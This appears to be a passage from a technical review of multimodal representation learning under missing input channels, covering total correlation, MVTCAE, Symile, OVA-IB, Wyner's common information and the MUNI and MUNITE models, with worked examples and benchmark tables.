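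The reduction can be negative. Suppose two channels carry independent fair bits and Z records only whether they match. Neither channel alone gives any information about Z, but the pair determines it. The reduction is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, because knowing whether the bits match makes the two independent channels dependent. When Y is a comparison of this kind, a Z that stores only Y scores worse than a Z that stores nothing.

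### Completeness

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2020) set a stricter requirement in *Deep Partial Multi-View Learning*. They call a representation complete if a function fm can reconstruct each channel from it, so that xm = fm(z). Z must then keep the information private to each channel. The channels are also independent given z, because z fully determines each one. Any task that requires φ(xm) from a single channel can use φ(fm(z)) instead.

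Their method, CPM-Nets, has no encoder in the usual sense. Each training example n starts with a random latent vector zn, and training alternates between adjusting the decoders and adjusting these vectors. It minimises

Σ_m snm ‖fm(zn) − xnm‖²

where snm is 1 if example n includes channel m and 0 otherwise. A missing channel contributes nothing to the loss. Examples with different gaps still receive vectors in the same space, so a classifier can compare them. For classification, a second term groups the vectors by label.

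CPM-Nets has to find the vector for a new example by gradient descent, which takes longer than one pass through an encoder. The training vectors were also fitted partly to labels, which new examples lack, so CPM-Nets retunes the decoders before use to reduce the mismatch.

The argument for completeness assumes that every channel is present and that reconstruction is perfect. When a channel is missing, a vector can reconstruct the available channels exactly and still produce nonsense for the absent one, because that example's loss has no term for it. Only what the decoders learned from other examples constrains the missing channel's reconstruction. An exact copy of the whole input is also complete, so this definition has the same weakness as the total correlation objective. Both describe a good Z for complete data but not how to infer that Z from part of the data.

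### MVTCAE

Hwang and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with the Multi-View Total Correlation Auto-Encoder, or MVTCAE. It returns to fast encoders and takes the reduction in total correlation as its starting point. Neither of the mutual information terms in the reduction can be computed directly, so the first step is to replace them with bounds:

TC(X) − TC(X|Z) ≥ Σ [H(Xm) + E log q(xm|z)] − E D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

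The decoder q gives a lower bound on each I(Xm;Z), and the divergence of the joint encoder p(z|x) from a fixed prior r(z) gives an upper bound on I(X;Z). The entropies H(Xm) depend only on the data, so they don't affect training, and the remaining terms are essentially the ELBO of a multimodal VAE. Training the earlier VAEs therefore maximised a bound on the same reduction in total correlation.

Hwang and colleagues identify two problems with this bound. It assumes complete input, and it can produce what they call an unbalanced representation. If one channel contains enough to reconstruct the others, the encoder can rely on that channel and ignore the rest without losing much. The copy of the first sensor is a small example of this.

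The second step rewrites the exact reduction. Let X−m stand for all the channels except m. Whichever channel one starts with, the information that Z holds about the input splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Xm;Z) + I(X−m;Z|Xm)

The second part is what Z contains beyond what one could infer from channel m. Averaging this identity over the channels and substituting it into the reduction gives

TC(X) − TC(X|Z) = (1/M) Σ [(M − 1) I(Xm;Z) − I(X−m;Z|Xm)]

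For the three sensors with Z = Y, this is 2 × 0.531 − 0.331 = 0.731 bits, as before. The rewriting does not change any score, so a copy of the first sensor still gets 0.640 bits. The new form is useful because it suggests another bound.

In the third step, each channel gets its own encoder rm(z|xm), and the model replaces I(X−m;Z|Xm) with the upper bound

E D(p(z|x)‖rm(z|xm))

This divergence is small when the encoder for channel m alone gives nearly the same distribution as the joint encoder, which uses every channel. Minimising it trains the single-channel encoder to predict the joint encoder's output, and penalises the joint encoder for encoding content that cannot be predicted from single channels.

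The direction of the divergence affects the variance of the Gaussian fitted for rm. Suppose that for a given reading xm, the joint encoder's mean is −1 half of the time and +1 the other half, depending on the other channels, with a variance of 0.01 each time. Under MVTCAE's divergence, the best single Gaussian for rm has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01, which is wide enough to cover both possibilities. Under the reverse divergence, which the earlier multimodal VAE mmJSD uses, the best Gaussian has the same mean but a variance of 0.01, so it is concentrated around 0, where values almost never occur.

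MVTCAE combines the two bounds with a weight α between 0 and 1. Leaving out the constant entropies, training maximises

((M − α)/M) Σ E log q(xm|z) − (α/M) Σ E D(p(z|x)‖rm(z|xm)) − (1 − α) E D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

Setting α = 0 gives the first bound, and setting α = 1 removes the prior and leaves only the pull between encoders. Hwang and colleagues keep α below 1 because otherwise the single-channel encoders can memorise a small training set instead of learning to infer Z.

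The last step is to choose the joint encoder. MVTCAE uses a product of experts, so p(z|x) is the product of the r_m for the channels that are present. If a training example lacks a channel, the model also sets the decoder's variance for that channel to infinity, which removes the channel from the reconstruction loss.

The earlier two-channel Gaussian example shows how the pull works with a product. The channels had means of 2 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.25, and their product had a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 0.2. The product's divergence is 2.43 bits from channel 1's distribution and 0.48 bits from channel 2's. With a variance of 4 for channel 1, the divergences would have been 2.00 and 0.04 bits. The objective thus penalises channel 1 for a variance too small for its distance from the joint estimate, a correction that matters even when no channel is missing.

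### Why the pull matters more than total correlation

The two bounds equal the same quantity when they are tight, so total correlation gives no reason to prefer one of them. A model could also maximise the exact reduction by copying its input. The second bound differs because it contains encoders that each have to predict the joint Z from one channel. Every complete example trains these encoders to do this, even though none of its channels is missing.

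Private information can stay in Z despite the pull. Encoding a background that only channel 1 records makes Z harder for every other encoder to predict, but it improves the reconstruction of channel 1 by an equal amount when the bounds are tight. If the background stays in Z, the other encoders have to give it a wide variance. When channel 1 is absent, Z is then uncertain about the background but can remain precise about whatever the channels share.

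The pull term compares each single channel with the full set. MVTCAE relies on the product rule and its independence assumption for combinations of several, but not all, channels. F2C and SMuCo later applied the approach to agents that act over time.

### The experiments of 2021

Hwang and colleagues compared MVTCAE with MVAE, MMVAE, MoPoE and mmJSD. On PolyMNIST, they trained each model on 60,000 complete, unlabeled examples. They then froze the encoders, trained a linear classifier on Z computed from complete inputs, and tested it on Z computed from every subset of channels. The classifier therefore worked only if the encoders mapped a partial input to roughly the same place in the latent space as the complete one.

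Accuracy with MVTCAE was 94% from one image and 99% from two, higher than with any other model. MVTCAE also had the best image quality for every combination of inputs tested. It was the most coherent model except when only one image was available, which is the most severe case of missing channels. PolyMNIST is an easy test of robustness because every channel shows the digit.

MVAE used the same product rule and did worse, which supports the idea that the training objective made the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pull, though, because MVAE also trains on random subsets of channels.

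The second test used Caltech-101 photographs, each described by six sets of visual features with 40 to 1,984 numbers per set. Each set keeps only part of the information in the photograph, so one set may not determine another. The task was to reconstruct the largest set, a histogram of edge directions, from the other five. The researchers started with one input set and added the others one at a time. MVTCAE's error fell as sets were added, most sharply with the fourth, although with only one set it was slightly higher than some other models' errors. MMVAE and mmJSD barely improved with more input. MVAE had the largest error.

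The researchers then repeated the training with half of the channel data missing. MVTCAE still improved with each added channel, while MMVAE, mmJSD and MoPoE sometimes did worse with more input. MVAE did better than when trained on complete data, probably because the gaps forced its encoders to work separately. The best α was 0.9 for complete training data and 0.8 for incomplete data, so the prior was more useful when there was less training data.

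Finally, they trained MVTCAE on six image datasets with up to 50% of the channel data deleted at random, which is the easiest case, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting Z. On the four datasets with at least three channels, MVTCAE beat the other VAEs and CPM-Nets, including a version of CPM-Nets that used labels while learning its representation. Its lead was largest when 30% to 50% of the data was missing.

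### Symile and contrastive learning

MVTCAE has to reconstruct its inputs, which takes a lot of computation for images and sound. Contrastive learning avoids this. In CLIP, the best-known example, an image encoder and a text encoder each output a vector, and training raises the dot product of an image with its own caption above its dot products with other captions in the batch. This maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two channels. With three or more channels, a common approach is to add up the CLIP losses for every pair of channels.

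*Contrasting with Symile* (Saporta, Puli and colleagues, 2024) shows that pairwise losses can miss information that channels carry only jointly. In the XOR example, every pair of channels is independent, so pairwise losses provide no useful training signal. The paper's CLIP model predicted the second bit from the first and third with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, although those two bits determine it completely.

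Symile instead maximises a bound on the total correlation among the channels. For three channels, one of N candidate triples is genuine, and the others mix parts from different examples. The model gives each triple a score g, and the bound is

TC(X) ≥ log N + E log [exp g(genuine triple) / Σ exp g(each candidate)]

The score extends the dot product to three vectors by multiplying them element by element and summing the results. It solves the XOR problem directly because, if 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, the product of the three numbers is +1 for every triple that satisfies XOR and −1 for the rest.

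Symile uses total correlation differently from MVTCAE. MVTCAE computes one Z and measures how much of the dependence among the channels it explains. Symile computes a separate vector for each channel and is trained to preserve that dependence in the vectors. Saporta and colleagues prove that with optimal encoders, the product of the vectors from any subset of channels keeps all the information that the subset carries about the other channels.

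Their largest experiment combined speech, images and text. The text contained one word in each of several languages, and each word named a different kind of object. The language of a spoken clip indicated which word named the object in the image. The model had to use the text and speech to find an image of the right kind of object, out of 1,000 kinds. Each version of the dataset had 10 million training examples. The last column shows the best possible accuracy without the speech, when every word in the text is equally likely to be the right one.

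| Languages | Symile | Pairwise CLIP | Limit without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.9% | 47.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 18.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 9.4% | 10% |

Symile's advantage over pairwise CLIP is large because the task requires both inputs. For the same reason, no method could match Symile's accuracy if the speech were missing. The advantage was smaller on data from 11,622 hospital admissions, where real channels overlap less neatly. Given an electrocardiogram and blood tests, Symile picked the patient's later chest X-ray from ten candidates with 43.5% accuracy, compared with 38.7% for pairwise CLIP.

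Saporta and colleagues also trained Symile with each channel missing half the time, which left only 12.5% of the examples complete. Each encoder received an added input indicating whether its channel was missing. Accuracy on the two-language task fell only from 93.9% to 90.6%. All the test examples were complete, so this result shows that Symile can learn from data with gaps, but not how well it works when a channel is missing at test time.

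### Adding the label

Total correlation can also include the quantity to be predicted. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, use it to explain why classifiers trained on several channels often neglect the weaker ones. For vectors z1 from sound and z2 from video, ordinary training maximises

I(Y;z1,z2) = I(Y;z1) + I(Y;z2|z1)

The sum cannot exceed H(Y). If Y is one fair bit and the sound already provides 0.9 bits of it on the training data, the video can add at most 0.1 bits, even if it could provide 0.8 bits by itself. The video encoder then gets little further training signal, which becomes a problem when the sound is missing.

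Their loss, TCMax, maximises a bound on the total correlation among both vectors and the label:

TC(z1,z2,Y) = I(Y;z1) + I(Y;z2) + I(z1;z2|Y)

Here all the information that the video carries about the label counts, including what the sound already provides. The last term rewards features that vary together even among examples with the same label. If those features are unrelated to Y, they use up capacity without improving the prediction.

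### Dual total correlation and OVA-IB

A related measure asks how much of the channels' joint information lies in more than one channel. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the part of each channel that the others cannot predict:

DTC(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xm|X−m)

Dual total correlation is 2.269 − 1.768 = 0.501 bits for the three noisy sensors, 1 bit for the three identical copies, and 2 bits for the XOR channels. Total correlation is 2 bits for the copies and 1 bit for XOR. Dual total correlation is therefore higher for XOR, where no single channel can replace another.

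Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OVA-IB*, build a contrastive method on this measure. Each channel's encoder outputs a vector zm, and training maximises the average mutual information between each vector and all the others. The program projects zm onto the space that the other vectors span and compares it with the result, which requires no additional trainable parameters. The paper presents this as a way to maximise dual total correlation. Its own proof, however, shows that

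Σ I(zm;z−m) = TC + DTC

so the objective bounds total correlation just as well. The sum is 3 bits for the three copies and also 3 bits for the XOR channels. A system with three copies can lose any two channels and still know everything, while one with XOR channels cannot. Because the exact objective gives both the same score, it cannot by itself favour representations that survive such losses.

A second term in OVA-IB does distinguish them. It penalises the squared distance between each channel's vector and the average of the others, much like the pull in MVTCAE. Li and colleagues derive it as an upper bound on how much information a vector contains about its own input. The bound cannot hold in general, because it is zero for two identical channels with identical encoders, however much information their vectors contain. In practice, the term aligns the channels and helps performance. Removing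 it lowered performance on seven of eight benchmarks. With five channels, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%.

The paper also reports results for different subsets of channels. In the five-channel test, a model had to decide whether two sets of robot readings came from the same movement. The encoders trained on all five channels, and these are the accuracies with all channels and with one at a time:

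| Channels available | OVA-IB | Symile | Pairwise CLIP | Pairwise CLIP with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 95.9% | 83.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Camera | 90.8% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| Force | 95.4% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Arm position | 90.8% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| Depth | 90.0% | 82.6% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Optical flow | 87.1% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

OVA-IB, which compares each channel with all the others, performed best when every channel was present. With only one channel, it lost this advantage and averaged 90.8%, the same as pairwise CLIP with a bottleneck term. Symile did better with force alone than with all five channels, so the extra channels harmed its predictions.

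In another test, the model had to predict the position of an object that a robot arm was pushing. OVA-IB's mean squared error was 0.034 with all three channels and 0.039 with the camera alone, but 0.711 with force alone. The other methods' errors with force alone ranged from 0.656 to 0.735. Force readings probably contain too little information about the object's position for any of these objectives to make up for the lost camera.

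OVA-IB had the lowest accuracy of six methods on wearable-sensor data when only the wrist pulse was available (61.5%, against 64.8% to 67.3% for the others). Most of the results come from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. The predictor's input is the joined vectors of the available channels, so its length changes with the combination. This suggests that each combination has its own predictor, which would make the test easier than losing a channel during operation.

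### Estimating total correlation

Using these quantities to certify that Z still contains enough information would require their values, which the training losses don't provide. MVTCAE omits the channels' entropies, so its loss has no absolute scale. Symile's bound cannot exceed log N, because the second term is never positive. With N = 1,024 candidates, the bound is at most 10 bits, even if the true total correlation is 50 bits.

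*Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds* (Cheng, Hao and Carin, 2020) splits total correlation into a sum of mutual information terms. For the three sensors, the first two share 0.320 bits and together carry 0.411 bits about the third, so the total correlation is 0.731 bits. Each term can use an existing estimator, but the estimation errors also add up.

*Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (Chen, 2023) tested four such estimators on four-dimensional Gaussian data with true values from 1 to 10. Both the error and the variance of the estimates grew with the true value. Part of the error may come from the benchmark. The paper gives the true value as −log det Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, but the correct formula for Gaussian variables with unit variance is −½ log det Σ. If the experiments used the printed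 formula, a perfect estimator would have returned half the stated true value. The variance grows with the true value under either formula.

Chen then trained a network to correct the estimates based on how the estimators' losses changed during training. The network sharply reduced the errors, but on the same kind of Gaussian data it was trained on. The true total correlation of camera images or audio is unknown, so they don't provide comparable correct answers for training such a network.

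## Conditional independence and what the representation must keep

The multimodal autoencoders described so far assume that the channels are conditionally independent given Z. The assumption comes from a causal picture. A pedestrian crossing the road changes both the camera image and the laser measurements, so the two channels vary together. Once the pedestrian's position is known, only separate noise remains, as with the two microphones recording one speaker. With one common cause Z, the joint distribution of the channels is

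p(x1,…,xM) = Σ_z p(z) p(x1|z) ⋯ p(xM|z)

This equation restricts Z very little. A copy of all the channels satisfies it and also maximises the total correlation objective. With two channels, a copy of either one also satisfies it, since a channel cannot vary once its value is fixed. A useful definition has to single out one of these many possible latents.

### Two meanings of "shared"

Karakasis and Saad trace two such definitions to information theory in the 1970s. In 1973, Gács and Körner defined the common part of two channels as the highest-entropy variable that each channel alone determines exactly. Suppose two perception systems at a junction label every passing object, and one uses the label "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. Either label shows that the object is a light vehicle, so that category belongs to the common part, but the distinction between sedans and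 SUVs does not because only one system makes it.

A common part of this kind would be ideal when channels go missing, because any surviving channel determines it, but a little noise eliminates it. When the one-bit sensors each have a 10% chance of error, every combination of readings can occur, so a function of one reading always equals a function of another only if both functions are constant. The common part therefore has zero bits, even though two readings share 0.320 bits of mutual information.

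In 1975, Wyner proposed a definition that tolerates noise. His common information is the smallest amount of information that a latent variable can contain about the channels and still explain their dependence:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;Z), over every Z that makes X1 and X2 conditionally independent

Three latents that satisfy the condition for two of the sensors show the range:

| Z | Information about the two readings |
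|---|---|
| Copy of both readings | 1.680 bits |
| Copy of the first reading | 1 bit |
| Y | 0.742 bits |

Wyner solved this case exactly. If two fair bits disagree with probability a, the best Z is a bit that differs from each of them with probability ½(1 − √(1 − 2a)). The sensors disagree 18% of the time, so the formula gives 10%, which is each sensor's error rate. The best Z therefore has the same statistical relationship to the readings as Y, even though its definition does not mention Y.

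Gray and Wyner gave the quantity a practical meaning. In their setup, a sender delivers the first reading to one receiver and the second to another, using one link that both receive and a private link to each. Over many readings, the three links together must carry at least 1.680 bits per pair. At that total, the shared link must carry at least 0.742 bits, which leaves 0.469 bits for each private link. A shared latent with a separate decoder for each channel has the same division between shared and channel-specific parts.

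Wyner's definition extends to more than two channels. For example, let R, S and T be independent fair bits, and let the three channels record R and S, S and T, and T and R. Any two channels have 1 bit of common information, while all three together have 3 bits, because Z must account for the dependence within every pair. The Gács–Körner common part of all three is empty, since no bit appears in every channel. A latent limited to what all the channels share would therefore lose all three bits, although any two channels determine them.

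### When data determine the common factor

Fitting a model with this structure doesn't determine which Z it learns. As Karakasis and Saad point out, the likelihood depends only on the distribution of the channels, so two models can fit equally well with different latents. Training encoders to produce matching codes doesn't solve the problem either, because with a finite training set, sufficiently flexible encoders can give every channel of an example the same arbitrary code, even if the channels have nothing in common.

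Two theorems state when a method does recover the common factor. Both assume that each channel is a fixed function of a common factor G and a private factor Cm:

xm = vm(g, cm)

Lyu and colleagues consider two channels. They assume that G, C1 and C2 are mutually independent and that each vm is smooth and invertible, so a channel determines both of its factors. Each encoder outputs a shared block and a private block. If the encoders are invertible and training maximizes the correlation between the two shared blocks, each shared block is an invertible function of G. If each encoder's shared and private blocks are also independent, the private blocks recover the private factors.

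Karakasis and Sidiropoulos assume less and recover only G. Their theorem allows any number of channels, and the private factors may depend on G as long as they are independent of one another given G. For example, G could include darkness, which increases a camera's private noise. Each channel must determine G but need not determine its own private factor. The encoders must all output exactly the same code, which must reconstruct the channels as accurately as possible.

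These requirements keep private factors out of the code, but the code could still omit part of G, so the theorem also requires that the channels' average values given G together determine G. Suppose G encodes two bits, a and b, in a single number, and each channel equals 10a + (1 + 2b)c, where its private factor c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each channel determines both bits, because the eight possible values are all different. But the average given G is 10a, so a code that drops b reconstructs the channels as well as one that keeps it.

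In practice, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos replace exact agreement with a penalty and reconstruct each channel only from the codes of the others. Storing details found in only one channel then does not improve the reconstruction. Both theorems apply to unlimited data. Lyu and colleagues also bound how much a code learned from finite data can depend on the private factors, but neither theorem shows that the learned encoders converge to the common factor.

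Both theorems also require every channel to determine G exactly, so a system can lose all but one channel without losing any information about G. The guarantees therefore cover only the case where missing channels do the least harm. They don't apply to the noisy sensors, because no single reading determines Y.

### Criteria for an incomplete input

*MUNITE* (Yeo and Sung, 2026) builds on MUNI, a model that Yeo, Sung and a colleague introduced in June 2026. MUNI can generate any set of channels from any other set. Most of its decoders for continuous data are flow models, which turn random noise into an image or another sample in a series of small steps. Because such a decoder can generate a plausible background by itself, Z does not have to store one. The prior over Z is also a flow model, so MUNI can generate all the channels without any input.

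If ZA is the latent computed from the available channels A, MUNI has three criteria:

- Coherence requires TC(X1,…,XM|Z) = 0. Separate decoders can then reproduce all the dependence among the channels.
- Predictive sufficiency requires TC(XA|ZA) = 0 and I(XA;Xm|ZA) = 0 for every missing channel m. ZA must explain the dependence among the available channels and keep all their information about each missing one.
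- Minimality selects, from the latents that are predictively sufficient, the one with the smallest I(XA;ZA).

When every channel is present, there is nothing missing to predict, and the criteria reduce to Wyner's problem for M channels.

A latent can explain all the dependence and still lose information that a monitoring system needs. In the example with all three sensors, a bit drawn from the probabilities of Y given the readings satisfies coherence, but it carries only 0.711 bits about Y, while the readings carry 0.862. The drawn bit is 0 or 1 whether the sensors agree or split two to one, so it doesn't show how uncertain Y was.

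If the third sensor is missing, the criteria require ZA to keep more. The prediction of the third reading depends on how many of the other two sensors read 1. This count has an entropy of 1.5 bits and contains all the available information about Y, but it fails the first condition of predictive sufficiency because the two readings are still dependent given the count. When the count is 1, they must be opposites. The only latents that meet both conditions determine both readings, which takes 1.680 bits. The extra 0.18 bits identify which sensor read 1, which does not help predict either Y or the third sensor.

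Minimality is also a risk when only one channel records something important. The exact total correlation objective is unaffected by whether the latent keeps such private information, but minimality removes it. If only a microphone picks up the sound of a cracked bearing, the crack does not help predict any other channel, so the minimal latent omits it. The microphone's decoder could still generate the sound of a crack, but only at random, as often as cracks occur in the training data.

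### How MUNI trains its encoders

For each training example, MUNI selects a subset A of channels and a target channel m. It combines the encoders' distributions for A by the product or Hellinger rule and draws a latent, from which decoder m reconstructs xm. Training passes the reconstruction error back through the networks to adjust their parameters, but if m belongs to A, MUNI stops this signal before it reaches encoder m. Each encoder therefore learns only from how well its output helps reconstruct other channels. Encoder m's output still affects the reconstruction of xm, and decoder m still learns from the error.

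The prior has to learn which latents lead to coherent sets of channels, and latents from small subsets are poor examples. For any subset A, the dependence that ZA leaves unexplained is

TC(X1,…,XM|ZA) = TC(XA|ZA) + TC(missing channels|ZA) + I(XA;missing channels|ZA)

Predictive sufficiency makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second, the dependence among the missing channels. If only one channel is missing, the second term is automatically zero, and predictive sufficiency makes the third zero. MUNI therefore fits its prior only to latents computed from all the channels or from all but one.

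The prior also discourages superfluous content, because a complicated distribution of latents is harder to fit. Under idealised assumptions, MUNI's training provably selects minimal sufficient latents. The proof assumes that the networks are flexible enough, that optimisation succeeds, that the prior's weight is too small to outweigh any reconstruction error, and that latents with more information incur a larger penalty under the prior. It also applies this penalty to every subset, whereas the training objective includes it only for subsets of the two largest sizes. For smaller subsets, minimality depends mostly on the stopped signals and on whatever the shared encoders learn from other subsets.

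### Two correct predictions that contradict each other

Yeo and Sung show with a small example why predictive sufficiency is not enough when several channels are missing. Let U and B be independent fair bits. Channel 1 records U, while channels 2 and 3 both record U and B:

X1 = U and X2 = X3 = (U,B)

Suppose only channel 1 is available and its value is 0. The latent ZA = U is predictively sufficient because there is no dependence among available channels to explain, and U contains all the information channel 1 gives about the other two. Each missing channel is (0,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and a decoder that receives U can reproduce those probabilities exactly.

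The two decoders choose their values of B separately, however:

| Generated X2 and X3 | Probability in the data | Probability with separate decoders |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,0) | 50% | 25% |
| (0,1) and (0,1) | 50% | 25% |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 0% | 25% |
| (0,1) and (0,0) | 0% | 25% |

In half of the generated pairs, the two channels contradict each other, although each channel's prediction is as good as the available information allows. The dependence that U leaves unexplained, TC(X2,X3|U), is exactly 1 bit. More training can't remove it while ZA contains only U, and ZA can't include the true value of B because channel 1 has no information about it.

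### A distribution over complete latents

MUNITE resolves this by representing the uncertainty about B as a distribution over complete latents. Let Z be the latent that the model computes when every channel is present, in this case (U,B). For an incomplete input, the model learns the distribution of Z given the available channels. If channel 1 reads 0, Z is (0,0) or (0,1), each with probability 50%. The model draws one of these values and passes it to both decoders, so they always use the same B. In general, the missing channels have the distribution

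p(missing channels|xA) = ∫ q(z|xA) ∏ p(xm|z) dz, with m running over the missing channels

This reproduces the joint distribution if the channels are conditionally independent given the complete Z. A complete input gives a single value of Z, and an empty input gives the distribution of Z over the whole dataset. One network handles both cases and all partial inputs. MUNI instead uses a separate prior for an empty input and combines Gaussian encoders for all other inputs.

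MUNITE's network generates Z as a flow. It starts from Gaussian noise ε at time t = 0 and moves gradually towards a latent at t = 1. In training, the intermediate points are

zt = (1 − t)ε + tz

and the network learns to predict z from zt, t and the available channels. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average of all the values of z that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities.

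In the example, the B part of the latent is initially pure noise, so the best prediction for B is 0.5, a value B never takes. If the B part of zt is 0.5 at t = 0.5, the best prediction rises to 0.62. If it reaches 0.8 at t = 0.8, the prediction exceeds 0.999. Each run of the flow therefore settles on 0 or 1. One run gives only one possible Z, so an operator who wants probabilities has to repeat it with different noise.

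Training needs a target z, which the model can compute directly only for complete examples. For an incomplete one, MUNITE uses self-distillation, in which a model's better-informed predictions train its less-informed ones. Suppose a training example has channels 1 and 2 but not 3:

1. The network uses both channels to move from noise to an intermediate point zt, in four steps.
2. It predicts z from zt and both channels.
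3. It predicts z again from the same point, but with a smaller set of channels, such as channel 1 alone.
4. Training moves the second prediction towards the first, which it holds fixed.

Averaged over many examples, this should teach the network the same thing as the unknown complete latents would. If μ is the best prediction from all the available channels and f is the prediction from fewer of them, then

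E‖f − z‖² = E‖f − μ‖² + E‖z − μ‖²

The last term doesn't depend on f, so training f towards μ has the same expected gradient as training it towards z. Yeo and Sung prove this for a fixed representation and a fixed, perfect teacher that also produces intermediate points with the correct distribution. In practice, the teacher is the current network, which is imperfect and changes throughout training.

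The proof also assumes that channels are missing from the training examples completely at random, which excludes gaps caused by fog or overheating. This assumption doesn't strictly hold in one of the paper's benchmarks, where the gaps depend on which collection an example came from.

### What the benchmarks measure

The MUNI paper tests the model on a version of PolyMNIST with five channels: three images, a digit label and a quadrant label. All three images show the same digit in the same quadrant. The older models in the comparison use the same decoders and learned prior as MUNI. The first column below gives the share of generated images with the right digit and quadrant when both labels were available. The second gives the share of samples in which all five channels agreed when the models had no input.

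| Model | Both labels right | All channels agree |
|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 70.5% | 0.8% |
| MMVAE | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| MoPoE | 92.8% | 39.4% |
| Hellinger | 76.5% | 42.5% |
| MUNI | 93.5% | 48.4% |

The mixture's score of 16.3% is close to what its rule implies, since a model that follows one label, chosen at random, and guesses the other would be right 17.5% of the time. MUNI's lead over MoPoE is small when both labels are available. Given only the digit label, MUNI produced the right digit in 91.3% of images, slightly less often than MMVAE, MoPoE and the Hellinger model.

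Yeo and Sung then retrained MUNI to compare it with MUNITE. They removed one or two images from three quarters of the training examples, so these MUNI scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. They also trained two joint flow models, one continuous (CFM) and one discrete (DFM), that generate all the channels together without a shared latent.

| Test | MUNI | CFM | DFM | MUNITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
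| Right digit, given the digit | 98.4% | 24.0% | 72.2% | 99.4% |
| Images agree on quadrant, given the digit | 25.3% | 98.8% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Images agree on digit, given the quadrant | 10.7% | 16.0% | 46.1% | 99.0% |
| Images and label agree on digit, given nothing | 58.0% | 2.4% | 29.7% | 98.3% |

The second and third rows show the U and B example on real images. Independent guesses would agree on the quadrant 25% of the time and on the digit 10% of the time, and MUNI's scores are almost identical to these rates. When Yeo and Sung gave MUNITE's decoders separately drawn latents, agreement fell to 25.0% on the quadrant and 10.1% on the digit, so the shared draw accounts for the improvement.

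The second benchmark combines face photographs with age and gender labels, maps of facial regions, and maps of surface direction. Given the two labels, MUNITE generated photographs and region maps that agreed on 88.9% of pixels, compared with 60.4% for MUNI and 81.4% for DFM. DFM matched the surface map to the photograph slightly better.

The third benchmark uses images, text and audio. One of its measures, scored out of 100, is how high a generated item's intended partner ranks in a pool of alternatives. In MUNI's original test, images generated from text and audio together scored 93.4 when the partner was the audio. A mixture model with the same networks scored 88.2, and FlowBind, an existing model that generates any channel from any other, scored 86.4.

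In the later comparison, MUNITE produced better-matched images and audio than MUNI, scoring 83.3 to MUNI's 81.6 when both outputs were generated from text and 87.0 to 82.0 with no input. On a measure of caption quality, MUNITE scored lower than MUNI for images (37.4 to 44.4) but higher for audio (57.6 to 51.8). Removing self-distillation from incomplete examples lowered MUNITE's matching score with no input from 87.0 to 82.4, and allowing channels to train their own encoders lowered it to 77.5.

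All these benchmarks measure generation quality and coherence, but none measures whether a system can detect a hazard after losing a channel. Coherence can be misleading for that purpose. Given only the quadrant, MUNITE's three images agree on a digit 99% of the time, but the model has no information about which digit is correct. It samples the digit nearly uniformly, as it should, so the result would match a real hidden digit only about 10% of the time. Because the three reconstructions come from the same draw, their agreement is not evidence in the way that agreement among three cameras is, and an operator who sees only the reconstructions cannot tell which kind of agreement they show.

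### When the common cause is a fault

Channels can share a cause that is not worth knowing, contrary to what the causal picture assumes. A power fault or fog can make several channels vary together, just as a pedestrian can. Z has to represent these nuisances too, because conditional independence requires Z to account for all the dependence between channels.

Suppose a power fault, independent of Y, makes all three one-bit sensors read 0 in 10% of cases. Given three zeros, a model that ignores the fault assigns a 0.14% probability to Y = 1. The correct figure is 11.8%, because the fault produces three zeros whatever Y is. If Y = 1 means a hazard, the model understates the risk by a factor of 86. A latent that represents both Y and the possibility of a fault can give the correct probability.

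The objective can favor nuisances over hazards. Suppose three cameras all record without error whether there is fog, which is present half of the time, and whether there is a hazard, which occurs independently in 1% of cases. Fog has an entropy of 1 bit and the hazard 0.081 bits. Each contributes twice its entropy to the total correlation, so a latent that records only the fog explains 93% of it. The exact criteria require Z to keep both. But if Z has limited capacity, or training stops short of the optimum, the objective rewards keeping the fog much more than keeping the hazard, however much the hazard matters to people.

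Even a perfect latent doesn't show which part of it is the hazard. The identifiability theorems recover the common factor only up to an invertible function. If the factor consists of a hazard bit and a fault bit, a latent can store the fault bit and whether the two bits differ. Both versions contain the same information and explain the same dependence, but only the first has a separate entry for the hazard. Karakasis and Saad list as an open problem how to distinguish the factor of interest from a confounder that the channels share. Labelled examples can help if they include hazards both with and without the fault. If every labelled hazard comes from clear weather with the power on, a classifier trained on Z may learn to treat fog or a power fault as evidence of safety.

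## What can survive the loss of a channel

The criteria for a good latent describe what Z should contain. When a channel is missing, some of that information may be impossible for any encoder to recover.

### The data-processing limit

Once training is over, an encoder computes ZA from the available channels and perhaps some random noise. Given XA, then, ZA tells nothing more about Y. This leads to the data-processing inequality:

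I(Y;ZA) ≤ I(Y;XA)

The proof is short. Together, XA and ZA carry I(Y;XA) bits about Y, since ZA adds nothing. The same total equals I(Y;ZA) + I(Y;XA|ZA), and the last term cannot be negative. That term also appears when one compares ZA with the complete input:

I(Y;X) − I(Y;ZA) = I(Y;missing channels|XA) + I(Y;XA|ZA)

Better training can reduce I(Y;XA|ZA), the information about Y that the encoder discards, to zero, but it cannot change I(Y;missing channels|XA), the information that the missing channels would have added. In the example with three one-bit sensors, if the third is missing and the encoder passes on only the first reading, information about Y falls from 0.862 bits to 0.531. The missing sensor accounts for 0.120 bits of this loss and the encoder for the remaining 0.211.

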